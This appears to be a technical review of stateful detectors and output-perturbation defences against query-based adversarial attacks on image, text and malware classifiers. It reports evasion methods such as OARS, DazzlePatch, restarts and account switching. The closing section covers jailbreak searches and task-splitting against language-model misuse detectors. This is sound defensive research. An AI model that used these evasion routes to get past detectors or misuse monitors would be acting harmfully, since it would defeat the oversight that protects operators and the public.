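Park and colleagues measured false positives on several collections of ordinary images.

| Images sent as requests | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures in random order | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Streets filmed from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Night-time infrared images from aircraft | 16.92% | not usable | 1.29% |
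| Heads from successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

PIHA could not process the infrared images because they are grey. GWAD did best on every collection, but it still flagged nearly a fifth of the most similar film frames.

A fixed camera could be a harder case. If nothing moves, each frame is the same scene plus fresh sensor noise, as each HopSkipJump probe is the same image plus fresh random noise. The angles would then be almost identical, and GWAD might well flag the camera's frames as an attack.

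The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square succeeded in 5% of attempts. The same attacks succeeded in 75% to 98% of attempts against Blacklight. Park and colleagues also tried changing the random noise. Varying its size hardly affected detection. Large shifts in its average helped to hide the attack, but GWAD detected every NES and HopSkipJump attack until the shift reached 24% of the image's range of colour values. With a shift of 30%, HopSkipJump succeeded in 62% of attempts and NES in 10%, even if detections are ignored.

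These results mostly concern attacks that estimate a gradient from random probes. Ali and colleagues later found that both GWAD and QPA were much weaker against a version of the Square attack with an L∞ budget.

### Trends in the model's answers

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the model's outputs, even if customers see only labels. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier method, boundary detection, which checks the outputs one request at a time. The method looks for requests whose two highest class probabilities are almost equal, such as 0.46 and 0.45, because these lie close to the decision boundary. It flags an account that sends many of them.

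Lee and colleagues object that this may come too late. An attacker whose requests are already near the boundary has almost succeeded, and can finish from another account or with a substitute model. Honest customers may also send many ambiguous pictures, such as blurred or crowded scenes.

Lee and colleagues' own detector looks for a trend in the probability of the original class. An attacker chooses each step using earlier answers, so this probability should drift as the attack progresses. The researchers expect the probabilities for similar images that are not part of an attack to vary without a pattern.

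The detector first collects similar requests into lists, using a method close to Blacklight's. It rounds colour values with a secret offset and a larger quantisation step of 80, then occasionally moves a value up one more level at random. The chance of this extra move is

(1 / w) · (x mod q) / q

For CIFAR-10, the window length w is 20 and the step q is 80, so a colour value of 120 has a 2.5% chance of moving up. The same picture can therefore produce slightly different windows each time, so an attacker learns less from refusals.

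Lee and colleagues added this randomness partly because they had found a simple way past Blacklight. Their attack combines Boundary with a disguise that moves one value in every block of w up or down by q. In Blacklight's own tests, a similar disguise had stopped Boundary from making progress. Lee and colleagues' version produced an adversarial example, but they show only one successful picture and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often it works.

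### Testing a list for a trend

Once a list contains 15 requests, the detector takes the class that the model gave the first request and follows its probability through the list. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series are related to the values shortly before them:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over k = 1 to h

Here n is the number of requests, ρₖ is the correlation between values k places apart, and h is the largest gap considered. If the values are unrelated, Q is usually small. The detector flags the list if unrelated values would produce a Q this large less than 2.5% of the time.

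Suppose the probability falls by the same amount at each of 15 requests. The correlation between neighbouring values is then 0.8. If the test uses only neighbours, Q is 15 × 17 × 0.64 / 14 ≈ 11.7, which would happen by chance in about one in 1,600 lists. With a correlation of 0.1, Q would be only 0.18, which could easily happen by chance.

Lee and colleagues tested lists of 50 requests from five attacks: Boundary, Square, SimBA (which changes one pixel at a time), HopSkipJump, and a HopSkipJump variant designed to evade Blacklight.

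| Type of sequence (100 of each) | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Two-phase detector, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 97 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 96 | 0 |

The new detector made no mistakes in this test. The camera result is especially useful because similarity alone can't separate these images from an attack. But the detector's assumption will not hold for every camera. If someone walks slowly towards the lens, the model's probability for "person" could rise steadily from frame to frame, as it might during an attack.

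The result for noisy copies may also matter for attacks, because a batch of HopSkipJump probes consists of noisy copies of one image, and their answers need not show any trend. If they don't, the detector would have to recognise HopSkipJump by its binary searches and steps. The tests used only the first 50 requests of each attack, too few for HopSkipJump to finish its first batch of 100 probes, so they don't show how well the detector works later in an attack.

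Lee and colleagues tested OARS against only the first phase, the search for similar requests. The OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary never succeeded within 50,000 requests, but each test used just 20 pictures, so the true success rate could be as high as 14%. The same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues may therefore have used a weaker version of OARS.

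### Mixing an attack with other requests

All three detectors need to find an attack's requests among everyone else's. QPA does this through its links, since an unrelated picture doesn't normally join the attack's group. Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed four attacks together and limited them to 1% of the traffic. QPA flagged 97% of the attack requests on average when all four attacks targeted the same picture, and 94% when they targeted different ones. The false positive rate was at most 0.11% on every dataset. The presence of several attacks at once did not stop Grubbs's test from detecting them, perhaps because there were so many ordinary groups for comparison.

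GWAD is much more sensitive to mixing because it calculates angles between consecutive requests, and an unrelated picture between two probes changes those angles completely. It detected every attack when there were up to 1.5 harmless requests per attack request, about 80% of attacks when there were two, and almost none when there were ten. In a shared stream where 1% of requests belong to an attack, there are 99 harmless requests for each attack request, so GWAD couldn't work there without first separating the traffic.

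Park and colleagues therefore added a filter to GWAD and called the result GWAD+. The filter shrinks each picture to 32 × 32 pixels and keeps only the outlines, which take up 128 bytes. It then compares the outlines with those of the last 100 requests and passes the picture to GWAD only if it finds a match. With ten harmless requests for every attack request, GWAD+ detected more than 99% of attacks.

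At that ratio, the last 100 requests usually include about nine from the attack. If only 1% of traffic belongs to the attack and the requests are randomly mixed, there is a 37% chance that the last 100 include none, and the filter then discards the new attack request as harmless. Storing more requests helps, and GWAD+ worked equally well with the last 1,000. But the filter must again decide which images are similar, so an attacker might evade it by changing the outlines, or disrupt the angles by inserting harmless pictures with similar outlines.

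An attacker could also disrupt the angles by alternating between two pictures. To prevent this, Park and colleagues sort similar requests into separate channels and calculate the angles within each one. In a preliminary test with two pictures, this method detected over 99% of attacks.

Lee and colleagues' detector separates the traffic before it looks for a trend. They tested it by inserting the first 50 requests of each attack into streams of 7,000 ordinary images, including 2,000 camera stills. The detector needed an average of 20 requests to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. They shuffled the stills, which would have removed any natural trend and made false alarms less likely. An attacker could try to hide an attack's trend in a similar way, by sending independent probes in random order or adding harmless variants of the target picture.

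Boundary detection could handle mixing if it counted suspicious requests. If it instead measured the share of an account's traffic that was suspicious, an attacker could lower that share by sending easily classified pictures.

### Using several accounts or waiting

QPA keeps one graph for all customers, so splitting an attack among accounts makes no difference. But its daily reset is a weakness. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who stopped after each detection and resumed the next day would need an average of 333 days, based on an average attack length of 6,721 requests and 20 answers a day. A few very long attacks raise that average, such as NES on MNIST, which needed 49,570 requests. By the same method, Square would take about 19 days on ImageNet and SurFree less than four days on CIFAR-10.

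Park and colleagues did not test GWAD against an attacker who uses several accounts. If the operator keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker could switch accounts before the histogram is full. Alternating between accounts would not hide the angles by itself, because any three independent HopSkipJump probes give a value near −0.5. The operator could also shorten the histogram to 16 requests, so that an attacker would have to switch accounts about every 16 requests. At that length, GWAD still detected at least 99.4% of requests from HopSkipJump and Sign-Flip, another label-only attack.

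If all customers share one history, GWAD+ has the opposite problem. A service that handles 3,500 images per second would replace the filter's 100 stored outlines in about 0.03 seconds. If an attacker sent one request per second, the filter would almost never have an earlier attack request still in the queue, so it would discard nearly all the attacker's requests as harmless. Such a service would need a far larger memory and a faster way to search it.

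Lee and colleagues' detector can also combine requests from different accounts, but it keeps only a limited number of lists. In their tests, it held at most 51 of the compact tables that store windows and used less than about 26 megabytes of memory. When there are too many lists, it discards those that have gone longest without a new request. A busy service could have far more than 50 cameras and popular pictures producing lists at once. An attacker could then send fewer than 15 requests, wait for other traffic to cause its list to be discarded, and continue.

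## How detectors fare in independent tests, alone and combined with randomisation

In their designers' own tests, AdvQDet and GWAD stopped almost every OARS attack, and QPA stopped about 96%. Ali and colleagues retested all three in 2026 and got past each one, mostly by changing conditions that the original tests had held fixed, such as how the attack measures its perturbation budget and how often the attacker can restart.

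### The Square attack with an L∞ budget

Ali and colleagues gave the attacker the model's scores and counted any wrong label as a success. They tested GWAD on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 pictures, and QPA and AdvQDet on two different ImageNet classifiers, respectively, with 200 pictures each. Because the tasks and classifiers differed, the results don't show how the detectors rank against each other.

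GWAD was the easiest to defeat. The ordinary Square attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 8,000 requests, succeeded on 99.8% of pictures, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the requests. With a budget of 0.01, the attack still succeeded on 63.8%. Nearly all of those pictures also met the L2 limit that GWAD's designers had used, so the switch from L2 to L∞ doesn't explain GWAD's failure.

GWAD's long memory may be part of the problem, because it normally judges the last 256 angles and a Square attack can be shorter than that. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), successful Square attacks with the same budget took an average of 112 requests against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. When Ali and colleagues shortened GWAD's memory to 16 angles, coverage rose to 36%, but the attack still succeeded on 99.5% of pictures.

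QPA flagged 98.1% of the ordinary Square attack's requests, yet the attack succeeded on 32.5% of pictures. QPA first flags a Square attack on ImageNet after about 18 requests, and the answers to those early requests were often enough for the attack to succeed. A version that changes many squares at once succeeded on 59.5% of pictures, and QPA flagged 17% of its requests.

With an L2 budget, the Square attack had succeeded against QPA only 1% of the time. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that designers should test L∞ budgets, but the L∞ budget was probably much larger. Their L2 budgets were 0.5 and 1.0. If these are ordinary distances, they are far smaller than the L2 distance of up to 19.4 that an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The looser limit could account for much of the difference in success rates.

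AdvQDet performed best. The ordinary Square attack succeeded on 4.5% of pictures, always with its first request, when the detector had nothing to compare it with. Changing many squares at once raised the success rate to about 14%. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the requests in that version, so the attacker received about two answers from 700 requests. These successes were closer to lucky guesses than to searches, and they reflect a weakness of the classifier rather than the detector.

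### Restarts and a disguised search

An attacker who fails can wait for the operator to clear the store and try again with different random choices. Ali and colleagues simulated this by repeating each attack on the pictures where earlier attempts had failed. They also designed DazzlePatch, an attack that hides part of the target picture among unrelated image content during the search. The finished example contains only the target picture and must stay within the budget.

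The table shows the results against AdvQDet. Success rates are cumulative, and each run had 700 requests per picture.

| Runs so far | Budget in latest run | Square with many squares: success | DazzlePatch: success | DazzlePatch: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23% | 34.5% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39% | 55% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31% | 54% | 54% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49% | 75.5% | 53% |

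If the operator cleared the store every day, 22 runs would take three weeks. But the 75.5% also depends on the growing budget. The tenth run succeeded on only one more picture, while the eleventh, with the budget raised to 0.07, succeeded on 14. The AdvQDet paper used a budget of 0.05 and reported 0%, so 39% is the fairer figure to compare with it. Because the test used 200 pictures, the true rate behind that 39% could be anywhere from about 32% to 46%.

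Against QPA, DazzlePatch had a lower success rate than the many-squares attack after five runs (54.5% compared with 67.5%). However, QPA flagged only about 3% of DazzlePatch's requests, compared with 20% for the many-squares attack. This difference would matter to an attacker if the operator banned accounts after repeated flags.

The designers' claims about OARS mostly held up. In Ali and colleagues' tests, the OARS version of Square never succeeded against AdvQDet, even after four restarts, and had a success rate of only 7% against QPA. OARS was no longer the hardest test. All of these attacks used the model's scores, and Ali and colleagues leave label-only versions for later work.

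### A label-only attack that Blacklight never flagged

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested DPAttack, a label-only attack, against Blacklight and reported a detection rate of 0%. DPAttack makes many colour values brighter or darker together, and keeps a pattern if it fools the model with a smaller overall change. It doesn't need closely spaced probes to estimate a gradient.

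The 0% detection rate applies only to a variant of the attack that adds random noise to every request. Without the noise, Blacklight detected 77% to 78% of attacks. The attack succeeded 22% to 25% of the time without the noise and 41% to 43% of the time with it. The test was fair to Blacklight because it used the recommended settings for ImageNet and ended an attack after a single flag. Blacklight flagged most of the other label-only attacks in the comparison every time.

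However, Liu and colleagues allowed each attack at most 100 requests, so every failed attack ran out of requests without Blacklight stopping it. A longer attack would be easier to detect, because 100 requests form 4,950 pairs that might match, while 1,000 form 499,500. The added noise also shrinks as the attack reduces its changes to the picture, which makes later requests more alike. The result shows that short attacks can evade Blacklight, but it doesn't establish whether longer ones can.

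Short attacks are a realistic threat. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with a budget of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on 91% to 100% of pictures sent to Google Cloud Vision and 67% to 75% of those sent to Tencent. Successful attacks averaged 13 to 38 requests across the four services.

### What a credible test includes

Ali and colleagues recommend five checks: the false positive rate, L∞ budgets, random restarts, several realistic budget sizes, and an attack designed for the detector in question. Their results and those of Liu and colleagues suggest some more specific requirements:

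- Measure false positives with the threshold used in the attack tests, on pictures like those that customers send. Include similar classes and near-duplicates, and report the rate for each class separately.
- Use L2 and L∞ budgets of comparable size, and test attackers who see only labels as well as those who see scores.
- Report success and coverage at several request limits, from under 100 to at least 10,000, and let the attacker continue after a refusal.
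- Keep the budget fixed across restarts, so that readers can separate the effect of persistence from that of larger changes.
- Run the same attacks without the detector, and count the pictures that fall to the first few requests.
- Include an attack by someone who knows how the detector works and has tried to defeat it.

### Cropping and noise

A defence can also make the model's answers less useful to an attacker, without trying to recognise an attack. One way is to alter each picture at random before the model processes it.

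Ali and colleagues added random resized cropping, which cuts away part of the picture and enlarges the rest to the original size, to AdvQDet. DazzlePatch's success rate fell from 21% to 11% after one run, and from 75.5% to 49% after 22 runs. Coverage rose because cropping removed some of the unrelated content that hid the target. When the attacker increased the number of requests to 5,000 and made some adjustments, the success rate in a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

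Ali and colleagues didn't test cropping without the detector, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from less reliable answers. They also don't report what cropping did to the classifier's accuracy or the false positive rate.

An older method adds random noise to each picture. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that its effect depends on the ratio ν/μ, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the spacing of the attacker's probes. In the toy NES example, noise 20 times the size of the probes would typically change each answer by about 0.04, which would hide the difference of 0.004 that the attacker wants to measure.

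For attacks that estimate a gradient, Qin and colleagues derived an upper bound on the expected number of requests. It grows in proportion to

(ν/μ + √2/2)²

Compared with no noise, the bound is about 5.8 times as high when the noise equals the spacing, and about 229 times as high when the noise is ten times larger. But this is an upper bound, so the attacker may need fewer requests. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender needs a lower bound. The experiments are therefore better evidence. The table gives results for the Square attack with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 requests, using the most effective attack settings that Qin and colleagues found.

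| Protection | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 98% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 88% | 73.0% | 90% |
| Larger noise, with the model fine-tuned on noisy pictures | 92.4% | 62% | 71.2% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50% | 61.6% | 84% |
| Larger noise and adversarial training | 87.4% | 27% | 58.2% | 61% |

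Noise alone lowers accuracy by two or three percentage points and does little against the Square attack. The strongest combination works much better but lowers accuracy by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet.

Qin and colleagues did not test noise together with a stateful detector. The two defences might partly undermine each other, because an attacker can respond to both by spacing probes further apart. Wider spacing lowers the ratio of noise to spacing (ν/μ) and leaves fewer matching hashes. With noise and spacing both at 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But very wide spacing harms the attack. On ImageNet, increasing the spacing from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5% to 23%.

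Attackers can also respond to noise by sending the same picture several times and averaging the answers, and a detector could help against this. With ten copies of each picture and the same limit of 10,000 requests, Square's failure rate on ImageNet fell from 35% to 17%. Blacklight would flag the repeated copies. A service that returned its stored answer to an exact repeat would also make averaging useless, since the noise would be the same every time. The attacker could average over slightly different pictures instead, but would again have to make them different enough to avoid a match.

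*Counter-Samples* describes a defence that replaces random changes with calculated ones. For each request, it computes a modified version of the picture designed to work against the attacker, and classifies that instead. On average, the ten attacks tested failed in 74.7% of attempts on ImageNet and 67.7% on CIFAR-10. The defence keeps no record of past requests, but has to run an optimisation for every picture.

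### Changing the scores but not the label

A service that returns scores can alter them without changing the predicted label, so its accuracy stays the same. Many score-based attacks try to shrink the margin, the gap between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) makes small decreases in the margin look like increases. In its simplest form, it divides the margins into intervals and reverses their order within each one. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 10 as 8 and a true margin of 9 as 9, so an attacker who reduces the margin from 10 to 9 sees it rise from 8 to 9.

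Fu and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily adapt to AAA. When the reported margin stops falling, the attacker starts looking for pictures that raise it, and switches back when that stops working. An ImageNet classifier protected by the simple form of AAA labelled 73.4% of pictures correctly under the ordinary Square attack, but only 22.2% when the attack used this switching tactic.

Their own Dashed Line Defense cuts each interval into narrow slices that alternate between two rules. One rule preserves the order of the margins and the other reverses it. The default settings give these values:

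| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 9.0 | 9.90 |
| 8.8 | 6.96 |
| 8.6 | 7.02 |
| 8.5 | 9.55 |

An attacker who moves the margin from 9.0 to 8.8 sees a large improvement. After that, every smaller margin down to 6 looks worse, so the attacker rejects real progress. Reversing the search doesn't help, because the other rule then misleads the attacker in the same way.

Fu and colleagues tested four tactics with Square on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using up to 2,500 requests and a budget of 0.05. The table shows the share of pictures that one of the three classifiers still labelled correctly.

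| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Random noise | AAA, improved form | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Sometimes accept a worse picture | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse pictures less and less often | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Dashed Line has the best worst-case result, with 60.9% of pictures still correctly labelled under the tactic that works best against it. But that tactic leaves 58.1% correctly labelled even without a defence, so Dashed Line itself adds less than three points here. Its benefit comes from forcing the attacker to use an inefficient search. Fu and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but that holds only for the four tactics tested. A better tactic, or more requests, could lower the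 60.9% figure.

Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense takes a more direct approach, using the model's own gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a misleading direction. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 requests, it cut the Square attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. The rate was 43.4% with AAA and 47.3% with the method from *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which multiplies the model's raw scores by a random number.

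Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square on an ImageNet classifier. The better one succeeded in 30.1% of attempts against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. But neither version was well suited to Gradient Confusion, because the ordinary attack succeeded more often against it, in 33.8% of attempts.

These methods still distort the scores that some customers rely on. Gradient Confusion changed the probabilities of an ImageNet picture by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as AAA. Neither team tested its defence together with a stateful detector, and Fu and colleagues point out that theirs has no effect on label-only attacks. If customers don't need the scores, the operator could withhold them.

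### Attacks and defences that train against each other

An attacker can study a defence that stays fixed. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) let both sides adjust through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn a reward. The attacker's program controlled settings such as the step size and, in some tests, random alterations to the picture. It was rewarded for getting closer to the original picture. The defender's program was rewarded for catching attack requests and penalised for flagging ordinary ones.

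Their defence is a stateful detector that uses a trained encoder to compare each request with the last one it flagged as part of an attack. If the two are close enough, the service returns the second most likely label instead of refusing the request. The program sets the threshold for how close they must be, and can change this threshold with every request.

The tests used two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump and BAGS (a faster variant of Boundary). Each attack had to produce a specific wrong label within 5,000 requests. For comparison, the tests also included a version of Blacklight that returned false answers instead of refusals.

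| Attack on Blacklight | HopSkipJump success | BAGS success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 15% | 0% |
| OARS | 50% | 1% |
| Learned settings | 78% | 98% |

Hiding the refusals didn't protect Blacklight from an attacker who could learn from the labels alone.

The new defence did better, but the results depended on which side had trained last. BAGS with its standard settings never succeeded against it. BAGS succeeded in 30% of attempts after the attacker trained against a fixed version of the defence, and in none after the defender then trained against that attack. When both sides trained together, HopSkipJump's success rate ranged from 1% to 23%, depending on the training settings. A defence trained on one attack didn't always work against another. The OARS version of HopSkipJump succeeded in 50% of attempts before the defender trained against it and in 5% afterwards.

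Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also combined the detector with adversarial training. This cut the success rate of BAGS from 30% to 9% but reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.7% to 87.8%. The detector alone reduced it by at most about 0.3 percentage points. But the ordinary requests in these tests were CIFAR-10 pictures with some added noise, so the loss could be larger for customers who send near-duplicates.

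## Text, malware, model copying and language models

Attackers probe text and malware classifiers in much the same way as image classifiers, but they can't change a word or a line of code by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. Other attacks, such as copying a model, may not need requests that resemble each other.

### Replacing words in a text

Attacks on text classifiers usually replace words with synonyms until the label changes. TextFooler, as Feng and colleagues describe it, first submits the text many times, each time with a different word removed, to find which words matter most to the classifier. It then tries synonyms for those words. For a 200-word film review, the first stage takes about 200 requests, any two of which share 198 words.

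*Blacklight* includes a version of the detector for text attacks. It replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning, and joins the lists into one long array. As it does for images, it rounds the numbers, hashes overlapping windows and keeps the largest hashes. Texts produce shorter arrays than images, so Li and colleagues used shorter windows and fewer hashes, but they kept the threshold at half the hashes. Rounding may also help match synonyms, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

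They tested three attacks on a classifier for reviews from the film site IMDB.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average requests without Blacklight | Detection coverage | Success with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 86% | 537 | 99.7% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 100% | 669 | 99.7% | 0% |
| HardLabel (sees only the label) | 100% | 4,642 | 99.9% | 0% |

Blacklight first flagged each attack at its second request. Its false positive rate on film reviews was 0.49%, compared with under 0.1% for the four image test sets. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 340 million Twitter posts a day in 2012. At that volume, a rate of 0.49% would have meant about 1.7 million wrong refusals a day. The rate could be higher for short posts than for film reviews, since thousands of people write "happy birthday" or "great product, thanks" without copying each other.

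Feng and colleagues repeated the TextFooler test with 100 texts and a different classifier, and Blacklight again cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. They then adapted the attack using the idea behind OARS. The attacker uses refusals to estimate how many edits a request needs to avoid a match, then makes about that many edits to each request. This preliminary version succeeded in 78% of attempts, but it changed an average of 20% of the words.

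In a 200-word review, that is 40 changed words, which a reader would probably notice. The attacks on image classifiers stayed within the usual perturbation budget, so Blacklight seems to hinder attackers more on text than on images. Feng and colleagues expect that further work could reduce the number of changed words. Someone trying to get spam past a filter may not need that reduction, as long as people can still understand the message.

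### Treating a program as a picture

Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues (2022) say in *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* that attackers also query malware classifiers with a series of very similar files. The researchers designed a detector, which Feng and colleagues call IIoT-SDA, for a classifier that protects industrial devices.

IIoT-SDA arranges the bytes of each program in a grid, like the pixels of a greyscale image. An encoder turns the grid into a vector, which the detector compares with the 11 nearest vectors from the same account. If the vector is too close to them, the service refuses the request. Like Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector, IIoT-SDA uses an encoder and keeps separate records for each account, but it refuses requests instead of banning accounts. Its encoder was also trained with a different distance measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to features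 that normally vary a lot.

*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* gives a detection rate of 93.1% across a range of adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues got much less favourable results. They used a perturbation budget of 0.2, four times their budget for images. The table shows attack success rates, with the average number of requests per successful attack in brackets.

| Attack | Unmodified | Resampling only | Full OARS |
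|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 10% (52) | 10% (52) | 97% (3,924) |
| Square | 57% (120) | 97% (221) | 100% (615) |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 35% (1,960) | 100% (985) |
| QEBA | 0% | 21% (512) | 100% (675) |
| SurFree | 91% (210) | 91% (210) | 98% (455) |
| Boundary | 0% | 11% (395) | 30% (398) |

A single refusal ended each unmodified attack, so SurFree usually made about 210 requests without triggering the detector. Blacklight had stopped every unmodified SurFree attack on images. The larger budget probably helped SurFree. The detector's use of 11 neighbours may also have helped, because one close match is not enough for a refusal.

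These tests don't show that an attacker could produce working malware. The attacks change values in the grid as if they were colours, and Feng and colleagues rotated the grid in one test. A program with arbitrarily altered bytes will rarely run. Real attackers have to make changes that preserve what the program does, such as adding code that it never uses. One such change can alter many bytes, so successive files may be less alike than the requests in an image attack.

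*MalProtect* (2023) reports that earlier stateful detectors based only on similarity, or on spotting unusual inputs, are much less effective for malware because attackers create adversarial examples differently there. Its own stateful defence cut the evasion rate of attacks by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware.

### Using a model for an unintended task

In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker makes someone else's model do a different job. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who wants to diagnose medical pictures with an ImageNet classifier. The attacker puts each picture inside a coloured frame and assigns six ImageNet classes to each diagnosis. For example, the attacker might read the answers "goldfish" and "tiger shark" as the same type of skin lesion. The same frame has to work for every picture, so the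 attacker adjusts it until the answers are mostly right.

To find out how to change the frame, the attacker estimates a gradient for each picture xᵢ, much as NES does:

gᵢ = (b / qμ) · Σ [ℓ(xᵢ + μuᵢⱼ) − ℓ(xᵢ)] · uᵢⱼ

Here ℓ measures how wrong the answer is, the uᵢⱼ are q random directions, μ is the distance to each probe and b is a scaling constant. Each picture needs q + 1 requests, one for the picture and one for each probe.

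Zheng and colleagues used the 2019 detector's design, which can make at most one detection per 51 requests. They also tested an attacker who prepares the frame on a substitute model and uses the target only to improve it. The table shows results with AlexNet as the target.

| Pictures | Starting point | Requests | Accuracy on the new task | Detections | Share of possible detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
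| Skin | Random frame | 51,480 | 79.7% | 980 | 97% |
| Skin | Substitute model | 8,580 | 81.2% | 148 | 88% |
| Skin | Substitute model | 4,680 | 78.7% | 78 | 85% |
| Eye | Random frame | 134,400 | 79.3% | 2,266 | 86% |
| Eye | Substitute model | 14,400 | 80.0% | 208 | 74% |

Across all the tests, the detector made 83% to 97% of the possible detections when the attacker started from a random frame, and 68% to 89% when the attacker started from a substitute model. The number of accounts fell much more sharply than these percentages. For skin pictures, starting from a substitute model cut the number of bans from 980 to 78 and reduced accuracy by only one percentage point.

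The attacks with the fewest requests used q = 5, so they sent six versions of each picture. Most of the 50 neighbours in a detection must have been different medical pictures, not near-copies of one picture. The detector may therefore also flag a clinic that sends hundreds of skin photographs for legitimate reasons. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ImageNet pictures in random order, which doesn't measure this risk. They also assumed unlimited memory and didn't test an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

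### Copying a model with similar or varied inputs

Someone who wants a copy of a model can send it many inputs and train another model on the answers. Some copying methods produce near-duplicates. Hooda and colleagues give the example of Jacobian-based augmentation, which creates each new request from an earlier one:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, f(xₜ)))

The loss L measures how badly the attacker's current copy predicts the target's answer f(xₜ). The gradient shows which changes to the picture would make the copy's prediction worse, and η is the size of the change. If η is 5 brightness steps, a colour value of 120 becomes 125 or 115. The target's answer to the new picture then helps correct the copy where it predicts poorly.

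A trained encoder can recognise an altered picture as a version of the original. According to Hooda and colleagues, SEAT, a detector from 2021, forced attackers to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Blacklight might do badly here, because changing every colour value by 5 steps leaves too few matching hashes for it to flag the query.

An attacker can also copy a model by sending it thousands of unrelated photographs from a public collection. Each photograph adds new information for training the copy, and none needs to resemble another. A similarity detector therefore finds no matching requests, and PRADA's test of the distances between requests finds no artificial pattern. The operator might notice the number of requests or the range of subjects, but a customer sorting a large photo archive could send similar requests. SEAT's result therefore applies only to copying methods that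 build new requests from old ones.

### Why prompts are harder to match

Language models raise two separate problems for a detector. Someone searching for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, may try many versions of the same request, much as someone attacking an image classifier submits many versions of the same image. But someone can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions that cover different subjects and may share hardly any words.

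A detector that hashes short runs of words has difficulty matching paraphrases. "How do I reset my router?" and "What's the way to restore my modem's factory settings?" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no phrases. Comparing embeddings of whole prompts could match them, but it would also match prompts from thousands of honest customers with the same problem.

Shared templates cause the opposite error. Many applications put the same long instructions before each customer's text. If a prompt has 900 words of instructions and 100 words from the customer, about 90% of its windows are the same every time. A detector that flags a prompt when half its hashes match would refuse nearly every request from that application after the first. Removing the instructions before the comparison would help, but an attacker could then hide the important text in the part the detector ignores.

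Honest users also rephrase a question when the first answer is poor, and software resends requests after errors. Chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so consecutive requests overlap even when the user repeats nothing. A refusal can lead an honest user to try several more versions.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that the operator can follow each user through a stable account. The defence examines a buffer of the user's past requests and answers, and blocks the user if together they indicate misuse. Tracking requests by account makes the history easier to interpret, but an attacker may switch accounts, as with the 2019 image detector.

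### Matching the purpose instead of the words

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for language models that ignores which account sent a prompt. It uses two encoders to compare each new prompt with the prompts of all users. One encoder represents the prompt's literal request, and the other is meant to represent the larger aim behind it.

If a prompt is almost identical in meaning to an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same verdict. An honest repeat of an allowed question is therefore allowed too, whereas Blacklight would refuse it as a near-duplicate. If there is no such match, TwinGate makes a second comparison and refuses the prompt if its vector for the larger aim is too close to that of any earlier prompt.

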